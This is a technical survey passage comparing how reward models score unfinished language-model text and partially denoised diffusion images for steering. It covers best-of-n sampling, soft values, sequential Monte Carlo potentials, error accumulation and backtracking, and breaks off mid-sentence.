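# Scoring unfinished text and unfinished diffusion images with reward models

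## Unfinished text, unfinished images and the rewards that judge them

Reward-guided generation improves a generative model's output without retraining the model. The generator produces several candidates, a second network called a reward model scores each one for quality or fit to the prompt, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest score. Because generators build their output in many small steps, the program can also score unfinished candidates, drop the weak ones and use the remaining computation on the others.

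Researchers use reward models to score unfinished text from language models, which write piece by piece, and unfinished images from diffusion models, which make images by removing noise. These intermediate states have little in common. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, describe the diffusion methods as variations on a look-ahead function that predicts the final reward from an intermediate state, and they trace its counterparts in language models.

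### Text, token by token

An autoregressive language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text, until it draws a marker that ends the text. For a text of L tokens the probabilities multiply:

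p(y_1, …, y_L | prompt) = ∏ p(y_i | prompt, y_1, …, y_{i−1}), with i running from 1 to L.

The first τ tokens are the prefix. Ordinary sampling never revises earlier tokens, so every token in the prefix stays in the finished text.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, set the reward to zero at every token before the end marker and apply the reward function only to the complete text. A score for a prefix is therefore a forecast. Its natural target is the prefix's value, meaning the average final reward over all the ways in which the unmodified model might complete it. (Exact steering needs a close relative, the soft value, which averages the exponential of the reward and then takes the logarithm.)

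### Images, out of noise

A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers and turns it into a picture. In most large systems the array is a latent, a compressed representation that a separate decoder converts into pixels. Current generators generally use a variant called rectified flow, according to *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026). Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, give its mixing rule:

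z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t ε.

Here z_0 is the clean latent of a training image, ε is Gaussian noise, and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). As t grows, z_t moves along a straight line in the direction ε − z_0, which is called the velocity. In training, the network receives z_t, the time t and the caption, and learns by least squares to predict the velocity. To generate a new image, the sampler draws pure noise z_1 and walks back towards t = 0 in steps of size Δ:

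z_{t−Δ} = z_t − Δ · v(z_t, t),

where v is the network's output. Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, used 32 such steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 64 for two older diffusion models. Each step updates the whole array, and no part of the image is final before the last one.

The same network output yields a guess at the finished picture. Rearranging the mixing rule gives z_0 = z_t − t(ε − z_0). The true velocity is unknown during generation, but the network's estimate can stand in for it:

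ẑ_0 = z_t − t · v(z_t, t).

This is the one-step clean prediction, equivalent to taking a single step from the present noise level to zero. Older diffusion models mix signal and noise in other proportions and often predict the noise instead of the velocity, but a line of algebra gives the same estimate. The sampler computes v anyway, so the prediction requires no further run of the generator, as Guimarães and Perona point out. Decoding the prediction to pixels and scoring it still require compute.

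### Why the early prediction looks blurred

A network that minimises squared error learns to output an average. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (Gagneux, Martin and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a perfectly trained flow model, ẑ_0 equals E[z_0 | z_t], the mean of all clean images compatible with the noisy latent, weighted by their probability. *Denoising* (Milanfar and Delbracio, 2024) attributes the blur to this averaging, which removes more detail as noise increases. If a latent is equally compatible with a plate on the left and a plate on the right, the prediction that minimises squared error shows two half-transparent plates, which the generator would never produce as a final image. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) makes the general point that an average of valid images need not be a valid image. The reward of an average image also need not equal the average reward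 of the images behind it.

At t = 1 the latent is pure noise and rules out no images, so the ideal prediction is the mean of all images that fit the prompt. Features then appear in a fairly regular order. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, tracked the clean prediction in several pretrained models. With the prompt "a portrait of an aristocrat", a generic face shape came first, then blobs for hair or hat and body, then coarse facial features and colours, and last the fine detail of skin and clothes.

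Their explanation treats the images as draws from a Gaussian distribution. A feature then appears in the prediction roughly when the noise has shrunk to the size of that feature's variation across images. Under the straight-line mixing rule, a feature with standard deviation s (on a scale where the noise has standard deviation 1) reaches that point at t = s/(1 + s). A feature with s = 3 emerges around t = 0.75, and one with s = 0.1 only around t = 0.09. Layout varies much more than texture between natural images, so the outline appears first and the details later. Real images are not Gaussian, and Wang and Vastola find the Gaussian solution accurate mainly for the initial phase of generation.

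### Reward models and best-of-n

A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Developers commonly train it on pairs of outputs in which people have marked the one they prefer. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer output a to output b is 1/(1 + e^{−(r(a) − r(b))}), where r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Mudgal and colleagues trained two text reward models this way, one for helpful and harmless replies and one for summaries. ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series are similar reward models for images.

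These reward models learn from finished outputs. In *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2025) stress that the standard image reward models were trained only on clean images. Researchers therefore usually give them the decoded one-step prediction instead of the noisy latent. However, Mudgal and colleagues trained a separate scorer for text prefixes, and *DRM* (2026) introduces an image reward model that evaluates noisy latents directly and predicts human preferences with fairly steady accuracy across noise levels.

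The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n finished outputs independently, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model ranks outputs correctly, the chance that the chosen output is in the top 10% of the generator's outputs is 1 − 0.9^n, or about 34% for n = 4, compared with 10% for a single draw. Guimarães and Perona measured the effect on GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detectors to check whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. Picking the best of four images by ImageReward score raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.434 to 0.542, and that of the much stronger Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 0.713 to 0.747.

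The price is n complete generations, most of which end up in the bin. This waste is the motive for scoring earlier.

### Samplers with and without fresh randomness

A language model usually draws each token at random, so two copies of the same prefix soon diverge. Diffusion sampling can be either random or deterministic. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) writes each sampling step as the sum of the scaled prediction of the clean image, a term pointing back towards the current noisy state, and fresh noise of adjustable size. The same trained network works for every noise setting. If the fresh noise is set to zero, the starting noise alone determines the final image; otherwise, copies of the same latent drift apart.

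Flow models are deterministic by default. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing* that duplicating a promising latent is therefore useless for steering, because the duplicates all end as the same picture. They convert the sampler into a stochastic one that in theory has the same distribution at each noise level, so that duplicates can branch into different pictures. The converted sampler can need many more steps. When Yu and colleagues gave a stochastic sampler three times as many steps as their deterministic baseline, its rewards still fell clearly short. With a deterministic sampler, the remaining option is to start from many noise arrays, often called seeds, and drop the weak ones along the way.

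### One prompt through both generators

A language model asked for a short description of "three red apples on a blue plate" might have written "Three red apples sit on a blue plate, close enough to touch. The nearest" so far. The text already gives the number, the colours and the plate, and no later step can delete those words. The next sentences may describe light on the skin of the fruit, or they may add a fourth apple and contradict the opening. A scorer can only estimate how likely each continuation is.

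Halfway through image generation, at t = 0.5, the decoded one-step clean prediction would typically cover the whole scene, with a reddish cluster on a bluish disc and some sort of table underneath. The position of the plate may be nearly certain by this point, but the cluster may still become either three apples or four, and the stems, rim and shadows are blurred. Later steps can still alter every region, some much more than others.

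How reliable a score on this picture is therefore depends on the reward. A reward that responds mainly to layout may be close to its final value at the halfway point, while one that depends on the number of apples or on crisp texture may not be. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) offers some evidence that layout matters. On 256 GenEval prompts, early steps changed the PickScore of the clean prediction more than late steps did, which the paper attributes to decisions about composition. Part of the change could equally come from the pictures getting sharper from step to step.

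### Two senses of "informative"

Comparing how well scores on noisy latents and scores on text prefixes predict the final reward requires some care, because a score can be "informative" in two senses.

In one sense it refers to what the state determines about the ending. Complete the same unfinished output many times with the unmodified generator and score each result. If the rewards scatter widely, the state has settled little. For an unfinished state s and a final reward R, the variance of the reward splits into two parts:

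Var(R) = Var(E[R | s]) + E[Var(R | s)].

The first part comes from differences between states, and the second from what remains undetermined once the state is known. A state is informative in this sense when the first part makes up most of the total, a definition that does not depend on any scorer.

The second sense is how well an available reward model, given the unfinished output, ranks the candidates by final reward. The first sense limits the second, because the squared correlation between the final reward and any score that depends only on the state cannot exceed the first part's share of the variance. A poor scorer can fall far below that limit.

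A noisy latent can determine more about its final output than a text prefix does, yet give a practical scorer less usable information. With a deterministic image sampler, the starting noise at t = 1 fixes the final image and therefore its reward. An empty text prefix does not determine which text will follow, because it does not include the random draws that will pick the tokens. But the ideal one-step prediction from the starting noise is the same average image for every seed, so scoring it cannot separate a good seed from a bad one.

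Yu and colleagues describe both problems in images. Early pictures suffer from "severe information loss", and reward models trained on clean images misrank unfinished ones, favouring simple, cartoonish pictures with strong edges over softer ones that would have turned out more detailed. A better scorer could fix the second problem. The first is less fundamental than it looks, because Yu and colleagues use a deterministic sampler. Each latent therefore still determines the final image, although the blurred picture that the scorer receives lacks some of the information.

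### Language-model results as evidence about images

Much of the argument for steering image generators comes from work on text. Guimarães and Perona open with the lesson from language models that extra computation during generation can matter as much as extra training. Kim and colleagues cite the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the examples to follow.

Best-of-n can be borrowed from text generation for images fairly safely because it scores only finished outputs. It needs a sound reward model and candidates that differ enough to be worth choosing between. The candidates may not differ enough, since Yu and colleagues report that large flow models tend to give similar images for the same prompt.

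Guided decoding uses scores on prefixes to choose how a text continues. Mudgal and colleagues generated text in blocks, sampling several candidates for each block and keeping the one with the best prefix score. They matched the reward of best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. Their scorer was trained to predict final rewards from prefixes, while the usual image scorer is a reward model for clean images applied to a blurred average of possible final images. The tenfold saving is therefore weak evidence about images unless the two kinds of score are comparably reliable.

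Unfinished images are arguably easier to score than unfinished text. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) note in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* that steering a language model with a reward typically requires estimating the full text's reward from its prefix alone, while a diffusion model provides a rough version of the entire output that an off-the-shelf reward model can score. The usual reservation, which appears in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that this rough version, predicted in one step, is often inaccurate at the early, noisy steps, when dropping a bad candidate would save the most computation.

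## Theory: the value of an unfinished output and how particle methods use it

The harm an inaccurate early score does depends on what the score should have measured and how the sampler uses it. The theory below specifies both for any generator that builds its output in random steps, whether those steps add tokens or remove noise.

### The tilted distribution

A sampler that pursues reward alone can drift far from anything the generator would normally produce. Most of the theory therefore aims at a compromise called the tilted distribution, which reweights the generator's own distribution by the exponential of the reward:

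p*(x) = p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z.

Here p(x) is the probability that the unmodified generator produces the output x, and r(x) is the output's reward. The constant Z is the average of exp(λ r(x)) over the generator's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The number λ sets the strength of the steering: at λ = 0 the distribution is just p(x), and as λ grows it concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward.

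*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an equivalent definition, in which p* is the distribution that maximises the average reward minus a penalty of 1/λ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generator. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

The tilt can be steep in practice. Singhal and colleagues set λ = 10 and used ImageReward, which they say gives scores between −2 and 2. One extra point of reward then multiplies an image's weight by e^10, or about 22,000.

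### The soft value and the exact step rule

The tilted distribution describes finished outputs, but the generator produces each output step by step. A generation passes through states s_0, s_1, …, s_K, where s_0 is the prompt and s_K is the finished output x. In text, s_k holds the first k tokens. In diffusion, s_1 is pure noise and each later state is a cleaner latent.

The soft value of a state is

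V(s) = log E[exp(λ r(x)) | s],

where the average runs over all the ways in which the unmodified generator might complete s. At the start V(s_0) = log Z, and at the end V(s_K) = λ r(x).

Suppose the generation has reached s_k. Under the tilted distribution, the probability of moving to a particular s_{k+1} is proportional to the generator's own probability of that move, multiplied by the average weight exp(λ r(x)) of everything that could follow. By definition that average is exp(V(s_{k+1})). To turn the products into probabilities, divide them by their sum over all possible next states. The sum is exp(V(s_k)), because averaging over the next step and then over the remaining steps is the same as averaging over all completions of s_k. The result is the exact step rule:

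p*(s_{k+1} | s_k) = p(s_{k+1} | s_k) · exp(V(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)).

Multiplying the correction factors along a whole generation cancels the intermediate values and leaves exp(V(s_K) − V(s_0)) = exp(λ r(x))/Z, which is the tilt.

The derivation relies only on the generator's current state containing everything about the past that affects the future. A prefix has this property trivially, since it is the whole past. A noisy latent has it when the sampler computes the next latent from the current one and fresh noise. The derivation therefore applies whether the state is a string of final tokens or an array in which every entry will still change.

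In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the rule for a chain whose states can belong to any sets. They expect their theory to cover diffusion but test it only on language models. Madhow and colleagues start from diffusion and include autoregressive language models of bounded length as a special case. Diffusion differs from text in practice because its first random choice is the noise array itself, so exact steering has to reweight the starting arrays too.

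### A dictionary of names

Papers on text and papers on diffusion use different names and scales for this quantity. Uehara and colleagues and Madhow and colleagues call it the soft value function. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use twist functions, which multiply the model's probability of a prefix so that the product matches its probability under the tilted distribution. The best possible twist is the exponentiated value W(s) = exp(V(s)), up to a constant. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, call W the value function and treat a process reward model as an imperfect estimate of it.

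| Name | Used by | In the notation above |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value function | Uehara and colleagues; Madhow and colleagues | V(s), up to a scale factor |
| Twist function | Zhao and colleagues | An estimate of W(s) = exp(V(s)), up to a constant |
| Value function, process reward model | Rohatgi and colleagues; Golowich and colleagues | W(s) and a learned estimate of it |
| Potential | Singhal and colleagues | The weight for one step, ideally exp(V(next) − V(current)) |
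| Prefix scorer | Mudgal and colleagues | The plain average of r(x) over completions of s |

The prefix scorer is the only entry that is not a rescaled form of V. Mudgal and colleagues sample each token with probability proportional to p · exp(λ × average reward). This rule is optimal for a different objective, which weighs reward against drift separately at every token. They acknowledge that this tokenwise objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole texts.

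### A worked example

Suppose a generation is equally likely to go to state A or state B. From A, the finished output has reward weight exp(λ r) = 9 with probability 1/10 and 1 otherwise. From B, the weight is always 2.

The average weight is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 for A and 2 for B, so the exact tilt gives A a probability of 1.8/3.8, or 47%. A scorer that averages the rewards before exponentiating gives A a probability of about 38%. With λ = 1, the mean reward of A is 0.1 × log 9 = 0.22, and exp(0.22) is about 1.25, so the probability of A is 1.25/3.25.

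In text, A and B could be two openings of the apple description. A starts an unusual comparison that the model rarely finishes well, while B is a plain opening that the model reliably gives an ordinary ending. In diffusion, A and B could be two noisy latents. Under a random sampler, A occasionally becomes a striking picture with three distinct apples but usually becomes a muddle, while B always becomes a passable picture. The probabilities are 47% and 38% in both cases.

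The mean-reward rule undervalues A because it gives no extra weight to a small chance of an excellent result. If the final rewards from a state are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the soft value is λμ + λ²σ²/2, and the mean-reward rule omits the second term. At λ = 10, a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the soft value as much as 0.45 extra points of mean reward. The gap is largest for states whose final rewards vary most, which are usually early ones.

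The one-step clean prediction of latent A is an averaged picture, so applying a reward model to it would give yet another number. Practical methods have to estimate V, because computing it exactly would require averaging over every completion.

### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

Sequential Monte Carlo uses estimated values to steer a population of generations, called particles, towards the tilted distribution. The procedure is the same for prefixes and latents:

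1. Start k particles, either from k copies of the prompt or from k noise arrays.
2. Advance every particle by one step, which may be a token, a sentence or a batch of denoising steps.
3. Give each particle a weight based on its new score and its earlier ones. With exact values the weight would be exp(V(new) − V(old)).
4. Draw k times, with replacement, from the current particles in proportion to their weights. Strong particles may appear several times and weak ones may vanish.
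5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are complete, then return one at random or the one with the highest reward.

Adjacent latents differ very little, so Singhal and colleagues resampled only every 20 steps in a run of 100.

The program can also draw each particle's next step from a better distribution than the generator's, as long as it multiplies the particle's weight by the ratio of the step's probability under the generator to its probability under that distribution. This is easier for text because the vocabulary is finite. Zhao and colleagues can choose the next token in proportion to p times the twist, since the program can sum these products over every token. In diffusion, the possible next latents form a continuum, so methods instead nudge the latent along the gradient of the reward, or draw several candidates and choose among them.

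### Difference, max and sum potentials

Singhal and colleagues call their version Feynman-Kac steering, after the mathematical theory of such reweighted random processes, and call the step weights potentials. Any set of potentials is admissible if their product over the whole generation equals exp(λ r(x)). They compare three:

- The difference potential is exp(λ × (current score − previous score)). It favours particles whose score has just risen.
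- The max potential is exp(λ × best score so far).
- The sum potential is exp(λ × sum of all scores so far).

With the max and sum potentials, the last weight is exp(λ r(x)) divided by the product of the earlier weights, so all the weights multiply to exp(λ r(x)). With the difference potential, the intermediate scores cancel, and the product is exp(λ r(x)) times a factor that depends on the score of the starting noise. This factor doesn't matter if all seeds have the same starting score, as they would with an ideal one-step prediction from pure noise.

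Suppose λ = 1 and the starting score is zero. One particle scores 1, 1 and 1 at three checkpoints, while another scores −0.5, 0 and 0.5. At the last checkpoint, the difference potential gives the steady particle a weight of 1 and the climber a weight of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The climber gets the larger weight despite its lower score because the steady particle was already credited at the first checkpoint. Multiplied over all three checkpoints, the steady particle's difference weights are e^0.5 times the climber's, which matches the gap in their current scores. With max weights, the starting score of zero counts as the climber's best until the last checkpoint, and the ratio is e^2.5, or about 12. With sum weights, it is e^7, or about 1,100. Both the max and sum potentials count an early lead again at every checkpoint, so the final weight must correct for the excess.

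In the paper's comparison on GenEval, the max potential did best for all four Stable Diffusion models. With four particles on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average score was 0.616 for max, 0.578 for difference and 0.569 for sum. The paper attributes the difference potential's weakness to the reward's upper limit, because a particle that reaches the maximum early can't gain weight from further increases. Images were also less varied under the max potential, which fits its harsher selection. GenEval measures whether images match the prompt, so the result does not show that max comes closer to the tilted distribution.

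### Why wrong scores still give the right limit

Errors in the intermediate scores cancel out when there are enough particles. If the scorer in the example of A and B uses the mistaken weight of 1.25 for A, 38% of the particles are in A after the first resampling, which is too few. At the end, the difference potential divides each particle's true weight by its earlier score. Particles from A get 9/1.25 or 1/1.25, an average of about 1.44, and particles from B get 2/2 = 1. Reweighting 38% by 1.44 and 62% by 1 brings the share of A back to 47%.

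The same thing happens in general. Multiplying together the average particle weights from all the steps gives an estimate of Z, and Zhao and colleagues point out that this estimate is unbiased whatever the intermediate twists are. Golowich and colleagues add that, for any output x, the estimate of Z multiplied by the share of particles that end at x averages exactly Z · p*(x), even with few particles. If the estimate of Z never varied, the output distribution would therefore be perfect. It does vary, and they prove that

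distance from p* ≤ E|Ẑ − Z| / (2Z),

where Ẑ is the estimate. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With more particles Ẑ settles down to Z and the error vanishes.

Singhal and colleagues note that any choice of intermediate reward is consistent, meaning that it gives the tilted distribution in the limit of infinitely many particles. Even random intermediate rewards would be consistent, as long as the last weight uses the true reward. Consistency is therefore not evidence that scores on noisy latents are informative.

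### Why few particles give no such protection

The late correction can only act on particles that still exist. Suppose four particles are split evenly between A and B. With the exact weights of 1.8 for A and 2 for B, the chance that resampling leaves four copies of B is (2/3.8)^4, or 8%. That chance rises to 14% with the mean-reward weight of 1.25 for A, and to 82% if the scorer rates A at 0.1. Once every copy of A is gone, A cannot be recovered, whatever its final reward. With 4,000 particles and the same bad scorer, about 190 copies of A would survive, and their large final weights would restore the right proportions.

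Golowich and colleagues put a general bound on the damage. With N particles and H steps,

distance from p* ≤ H · √(C (D + 1) / N).

C is the largest factor by which a single step can raise W. D measures the score error as the chi-squared divergence between the distribution of states that the scores imply and the correct distribution. With five resampling rounds, C = 2 and perfect scores, 5,000 particles are needed to guarantee a distance of 0.1. Singhal and colleagues typically used four to eight particles. The upper bound may be pessimistic, so a small population can still work, but without a guarantee.

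Golowich and colleagues prove that even with perfect scores, the standard algorithm can need a number of particles that grows like √H, although one particle would be enough if it followed the exact step rule. The standard algorithm needs more because a particle's survival depends on which others happen to be in the population. Their modified algorithm avoids this problem by accepting or rejecting each move independently of the other particles.

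One experiment tested the theory by having a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, write a short story. The target was the model's unsteered output, so the exact values were known. The scores were then distorted in 50 ways, each favouring early prefixes typical of another style of story. With 32 particles and 64 tokens, larger score errors went with larger errors in the output distribution, as predicted.

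On ten mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, by contrast, scores with a larger measured error often led to more correct answers. Golowich and colleagues suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions but also lose some right ones, which matters little if one correct answer is enough. Image steering that returns only the highest-reward picture is similar. The theory describes how well a method reproduces p*, but a user who wants one good output may not need it to reproduce p* well.

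### How score errors build up

Language models and diffusion models both chain many learned steps, and *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* (2026) notes that the errors of individual steps can grow along the chain. That paper studies errors in the generator, but in steering, the scorer causes a similar problem.

Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the estimate Ŵ is within a fixed factor of the true value at every prefix:

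1/(1 + ε) ≤ Ŵ(s)/W(s) ≤ 1 + ε.

They show with a toy language that even this is not enough for simple step-by-step steering, in which one generation chooses each step in proportion to p · Ŵ. The generator writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the reward accepts only strings without c. Correct steering would choose a and b equally often. If the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%, the sampler picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. A string of 10,000 letters then has about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000. The standard deviation is only about 50, so the steered strings hardly overlap with the correct ones, even though no single score was off by more than 10%. In general, the distance from p* grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it reaches a constant level.

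In the other example, the scorer is correct but one step late, so it gives each prefix the value of the prefix before it. All candidates for the next token then get the same score, and the steering has no effect.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, analyse the same one-generation method, treating its text version and a diffusion method called SVDD as a single algorithm. They measure the scorer's accuracy by its Bellman error, the mismatch between a state's score and the average score of its possible next states. If that mismatch never exceeds a factor of 1 + ε, the distance from the target after T steps is at most 2Tε. With 100 steps, the bound is therefore informative only if ε is below half a per cent.

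Running many particles only partly relaxes this requirement. The number of particles in their guarantee includes a factor of (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)). For 100 steps, this factor is about 370 when the error is 1% and more than 10^24 when it is 10%. They also prove that in the worst case any sampler's running time must grow at least like (1 + ε)^(2T/3), so some exponential growth is unavoidable unless the error shrinks as the number of steps increases.

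### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues limit the build-up by letting the sampler delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, treats all possible prefixes as a tree and takes a random walk on it. From a prefix s, it moves back to the parent with weight Ŵ(s) or forward to a child s′ with weight p(s′ | s) · Ŵ(s′). Half the time it stays where it is, because the proof requires it.

When the values are exact, the forward weights add up to W(s), so the walk goes forward and back equally often. If the score of s is too high, its children's weights add up to less than that score, and the walk becomes more likely to go back. In the long run, the walk crosses each link between a parent and its child equally often in both directions. A finished text has only one link, whose weight depends on the true reward, so the walk visits finished texts in exact proportion to p(x) · exp(λ r(x)), even if the scores of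 unfinished texts are wrong.

Errors affect only the walk's speed. By the main theorem, about H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves suffice, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the finished outputs as close to the tilted distribution as desired. A constant error of, say, a factor of two therefore multiplies the running time by a constant instead of adding a bias that grows with the length of the text. If the walk stops at an unfinished prefix, the program has to run it again. These restarts bring the total to roughly H³ moves, which a simple modification reduces to H².

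The theorem requires the exact final reward and an error bound that holds at every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for scorers that are accurate only on average over the target distribution. This result requires about H⁵ moves and guarantees only that typical outputs of p* do not become much rarer than they should be.

The method was tested on several small tasks with trained scorers. In the three-letter language, it came closer to the target than step-by-step steering did, and the gap widened as the strings got longer. When a language model wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of their lengths fell from 92.2 to 69.8. These gains generally required extra computation.

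Golowich and colleagues later obtained similar guarantees for particles without backtracking. Particles can run in parallel, while the walk has to make its moves one after another.

### What would have to hold for diffusion

Rohatgi and colleagues prove their result for strings, and a version for noisy latents would need several further conditions.

The method must be able to return from an unfinished output to the one before it. A text prefix has exactly one parent, but many noisier latents could have led to the same cleaner one. A program can store the earlier latents and return to the most recent, so that the possible histories form a tree again. It cannot list all the next latents, but Rohatgi and colleagues already allow for large sets of moves by drawing candidates and rejecting some. The computation this takes is proportional to C, the largest factor by which one step can raise W.

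This factor must also be modest. If we know only that the reward is bounded, the factor could be as large as e^40 at the settings of Singhal and colleagues, but small steps should keep it far below that. Madhow and colleagues prove that, for a diffusion model whose target is a mixture of Gaussians, the variation of V within one step shrinks with the noise added in that step. Diffusion may have an advantage over text here, because a single denoising step rarely ruins a picture, whereas a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation. However, smaller steps mean more of them, and the running time grows with H.

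The hardest condition to meet is the uniform bound on score errors. An error of δ in a score, measured on the reward scale, changes Ŵ by a factor of e^(λδ). At λ = 10, an error of 0.1 changes Ŵ by a factor of 2.7, and the (1 + ε)⁴ term in the running time is then 55. With an error of 0.3, that term is about 160,000. The same arithmetic applies to text, but in diffusion the bound also has to cover the earliest latents, where the one-step prediction is least accurate.

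*VaLoP* (2026) contains some evidence on how errors vary with noise, although it concerns the gradient of the value, which some methods use to nudge the latent, rather than the value itself. In a two-dimensional example where the true gradient is known, the gradient computed through the one-step prediction became less accurate as the noise grew. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, guided steps based on that prediction or on a learned value model raised the HPSv2 reward less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. A bound that held at every noise level would therefore probably have to be loose.

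Good average accuracy does not remove the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee useful samples from a small mean squared error in the logarithm of Ŵ alone. Madhow and colleagues bound the distance from p* by the mean squared errors of the soft value, summed over the steps, but multiplied by a factor of e^(2B)/2, where B is the largest possible size of λr. With B = 20, as in the ImageReward experiments, the bound is too large to be informative. For both images and text, it is useful only when B is much smaller, which means much gentler steering.

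### Deterministic samplers

The analogy between text and diffusion fails when the image sampler adds no fresh noise. Each latent then has only one possible successor, so V(next) = V(current), and the exact step weight is exp(0) = 1 at every step after the starting noise is drawn. The tilt must therefore be applied entirely through the choice of starting noise.

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise fixes the final image, but estimated scores still change from step to step because the one-step prediction sharpens. The program therefore still computes unequal weights and copies the particles with high estimated scores. Identical latents produce identical images, so resampling only reduces the number of different images. Starting from k seeds, the method can return only an image that best-of-n would also have generated from those seeds, so its reward can't be higher than that of best-of-n's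 pick. Greedy decoding is the counterpart in text. It always takes the most probable token, so copies of a prefix also end the same way.

Singhal and colleagues avoided the problem by adding fresh noise at every sampling step. Flow models need the conversion to random sampling that Kim and colleagues proposed. Without it, early scores can only be used to drop weak seeds, and the benefit depends entirely on how well those scores predict the ranking of the final pictures.

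## Three ways to score an unfinished output

A program can estimate the value of an unfinished output by scoring it as is with an ordinary reward model, by completing it and scoring the result, or by training a separate network to forecast the final reward. Researchers have tried all three with both prefixes and noisy latents. The estimates below are on the scale of the reward, so they have to be multiplied by λ before they can be used as soft values.

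### Scoring what already exists

In text, the simplest estimate treats the prefix as if it were a finished reply. ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search), which Khanov and colleagues published in 2024, does this at every token. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, give its rule:

score(y) = log p(y | prefix) + β · r(prefix + y).

Here y is a candidate for the next token, p is the language model's probability, and r is an ordinary reward model that reads the prompt and the text so far. The program takes the candidate with the highest score, or samples one in proportion to exp(score). This rule is the same as the exact step rule, except that β · r(prefix + y) replaces the soft value.

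Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on complete replies may assign arbitrary scores to incomplete ones (prefixes). The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of complete replies, so two reward models that give those replies the same scores fit the data equally well, even if they score prefixes very differently. In the extreme case, a reward model could score every complete reply correctly and give every prefix a score of zero. Steering with it would change only the probabilities of the last token.

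The theorem describes what training permits, but a real network may behave much better. Many prefixes resemble short replies, so some of what the network learns about replies should carry over to prefixes. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports results that fit this. Replies from the language model Llama-7B had an average reward of 5.80 without steering, 7.85 with ARGS and 7.65 with best-of-20. The same reward model steered and graded the replies, so the gain is weak evidence of their quality. But arbitrary prefix scores would be very unlikely to raise the final scores this much.

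A second problem would remain even if the reward model scored every fragment sensibly. "Three red apples sit on a blue plate, close enough to touch. The nearest" is a poor reply if it stops there, but its value as an unfinished output depends on how the language model is likely to continue it.

Li and colleagues try to avoid both problems by scoring only at natural breaks. Their method, CARDS, finds the breaks from the entropy of the next token:

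H = −∑ p(v | prefix) · log p(v | prefix), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary.

Entropy H is low when the language model gives one next token nearly all the probability, as it might after "close enough to", and high when many continuations are plausible, as after a full stop. When H exceeds a threshold, the segment ends at the previous token. The reward model scores the text up to that point. If the score r reaches a target τ, the program keeps the segment. Otherwise it keeps the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/β), or discards it and samples another.

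Li and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a set of paired assistant replies in which people marked the more helpful or harmless one. The reward model was nearly as accurate at the entropy-based breaks as on full replies, and more accurate than with fixed-length segments. They conclude that the score at a break approximates the prefix's value.

That conclusion is too strong in one respect, because scores tend to rise with prefix length and true values don't. A prefix's true value is the average of the values of its possible continuations, so over many texts from the same generator, the average true value is the same at every length. CARDS raises its target τ as the text grows to account for the rise in scores. The raw scores may still rank prefixes of similar length correctly, but a program that compares prefixes of different lengths has to correct for the trend.

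An outside comparison supports the use of natural breaks. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag et al., 2024) compared several steering methods with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which retrains the language model on the preference data. GPT-4 judged the replies to 300 prompts. ARGS beat DPO on 24% of the prompts, and CARDS beat DPO on 38%. In a separate test with longer replies, ARGS often drifted into gibberish.

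For noisy latents, the equivalent shortcut is to score the one-step clean prediction:

r̂(z_t) = r(D(ẑ_0), prompt),

where D is the decoder. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, derive this plug-in estimate from the soft value in two steps:

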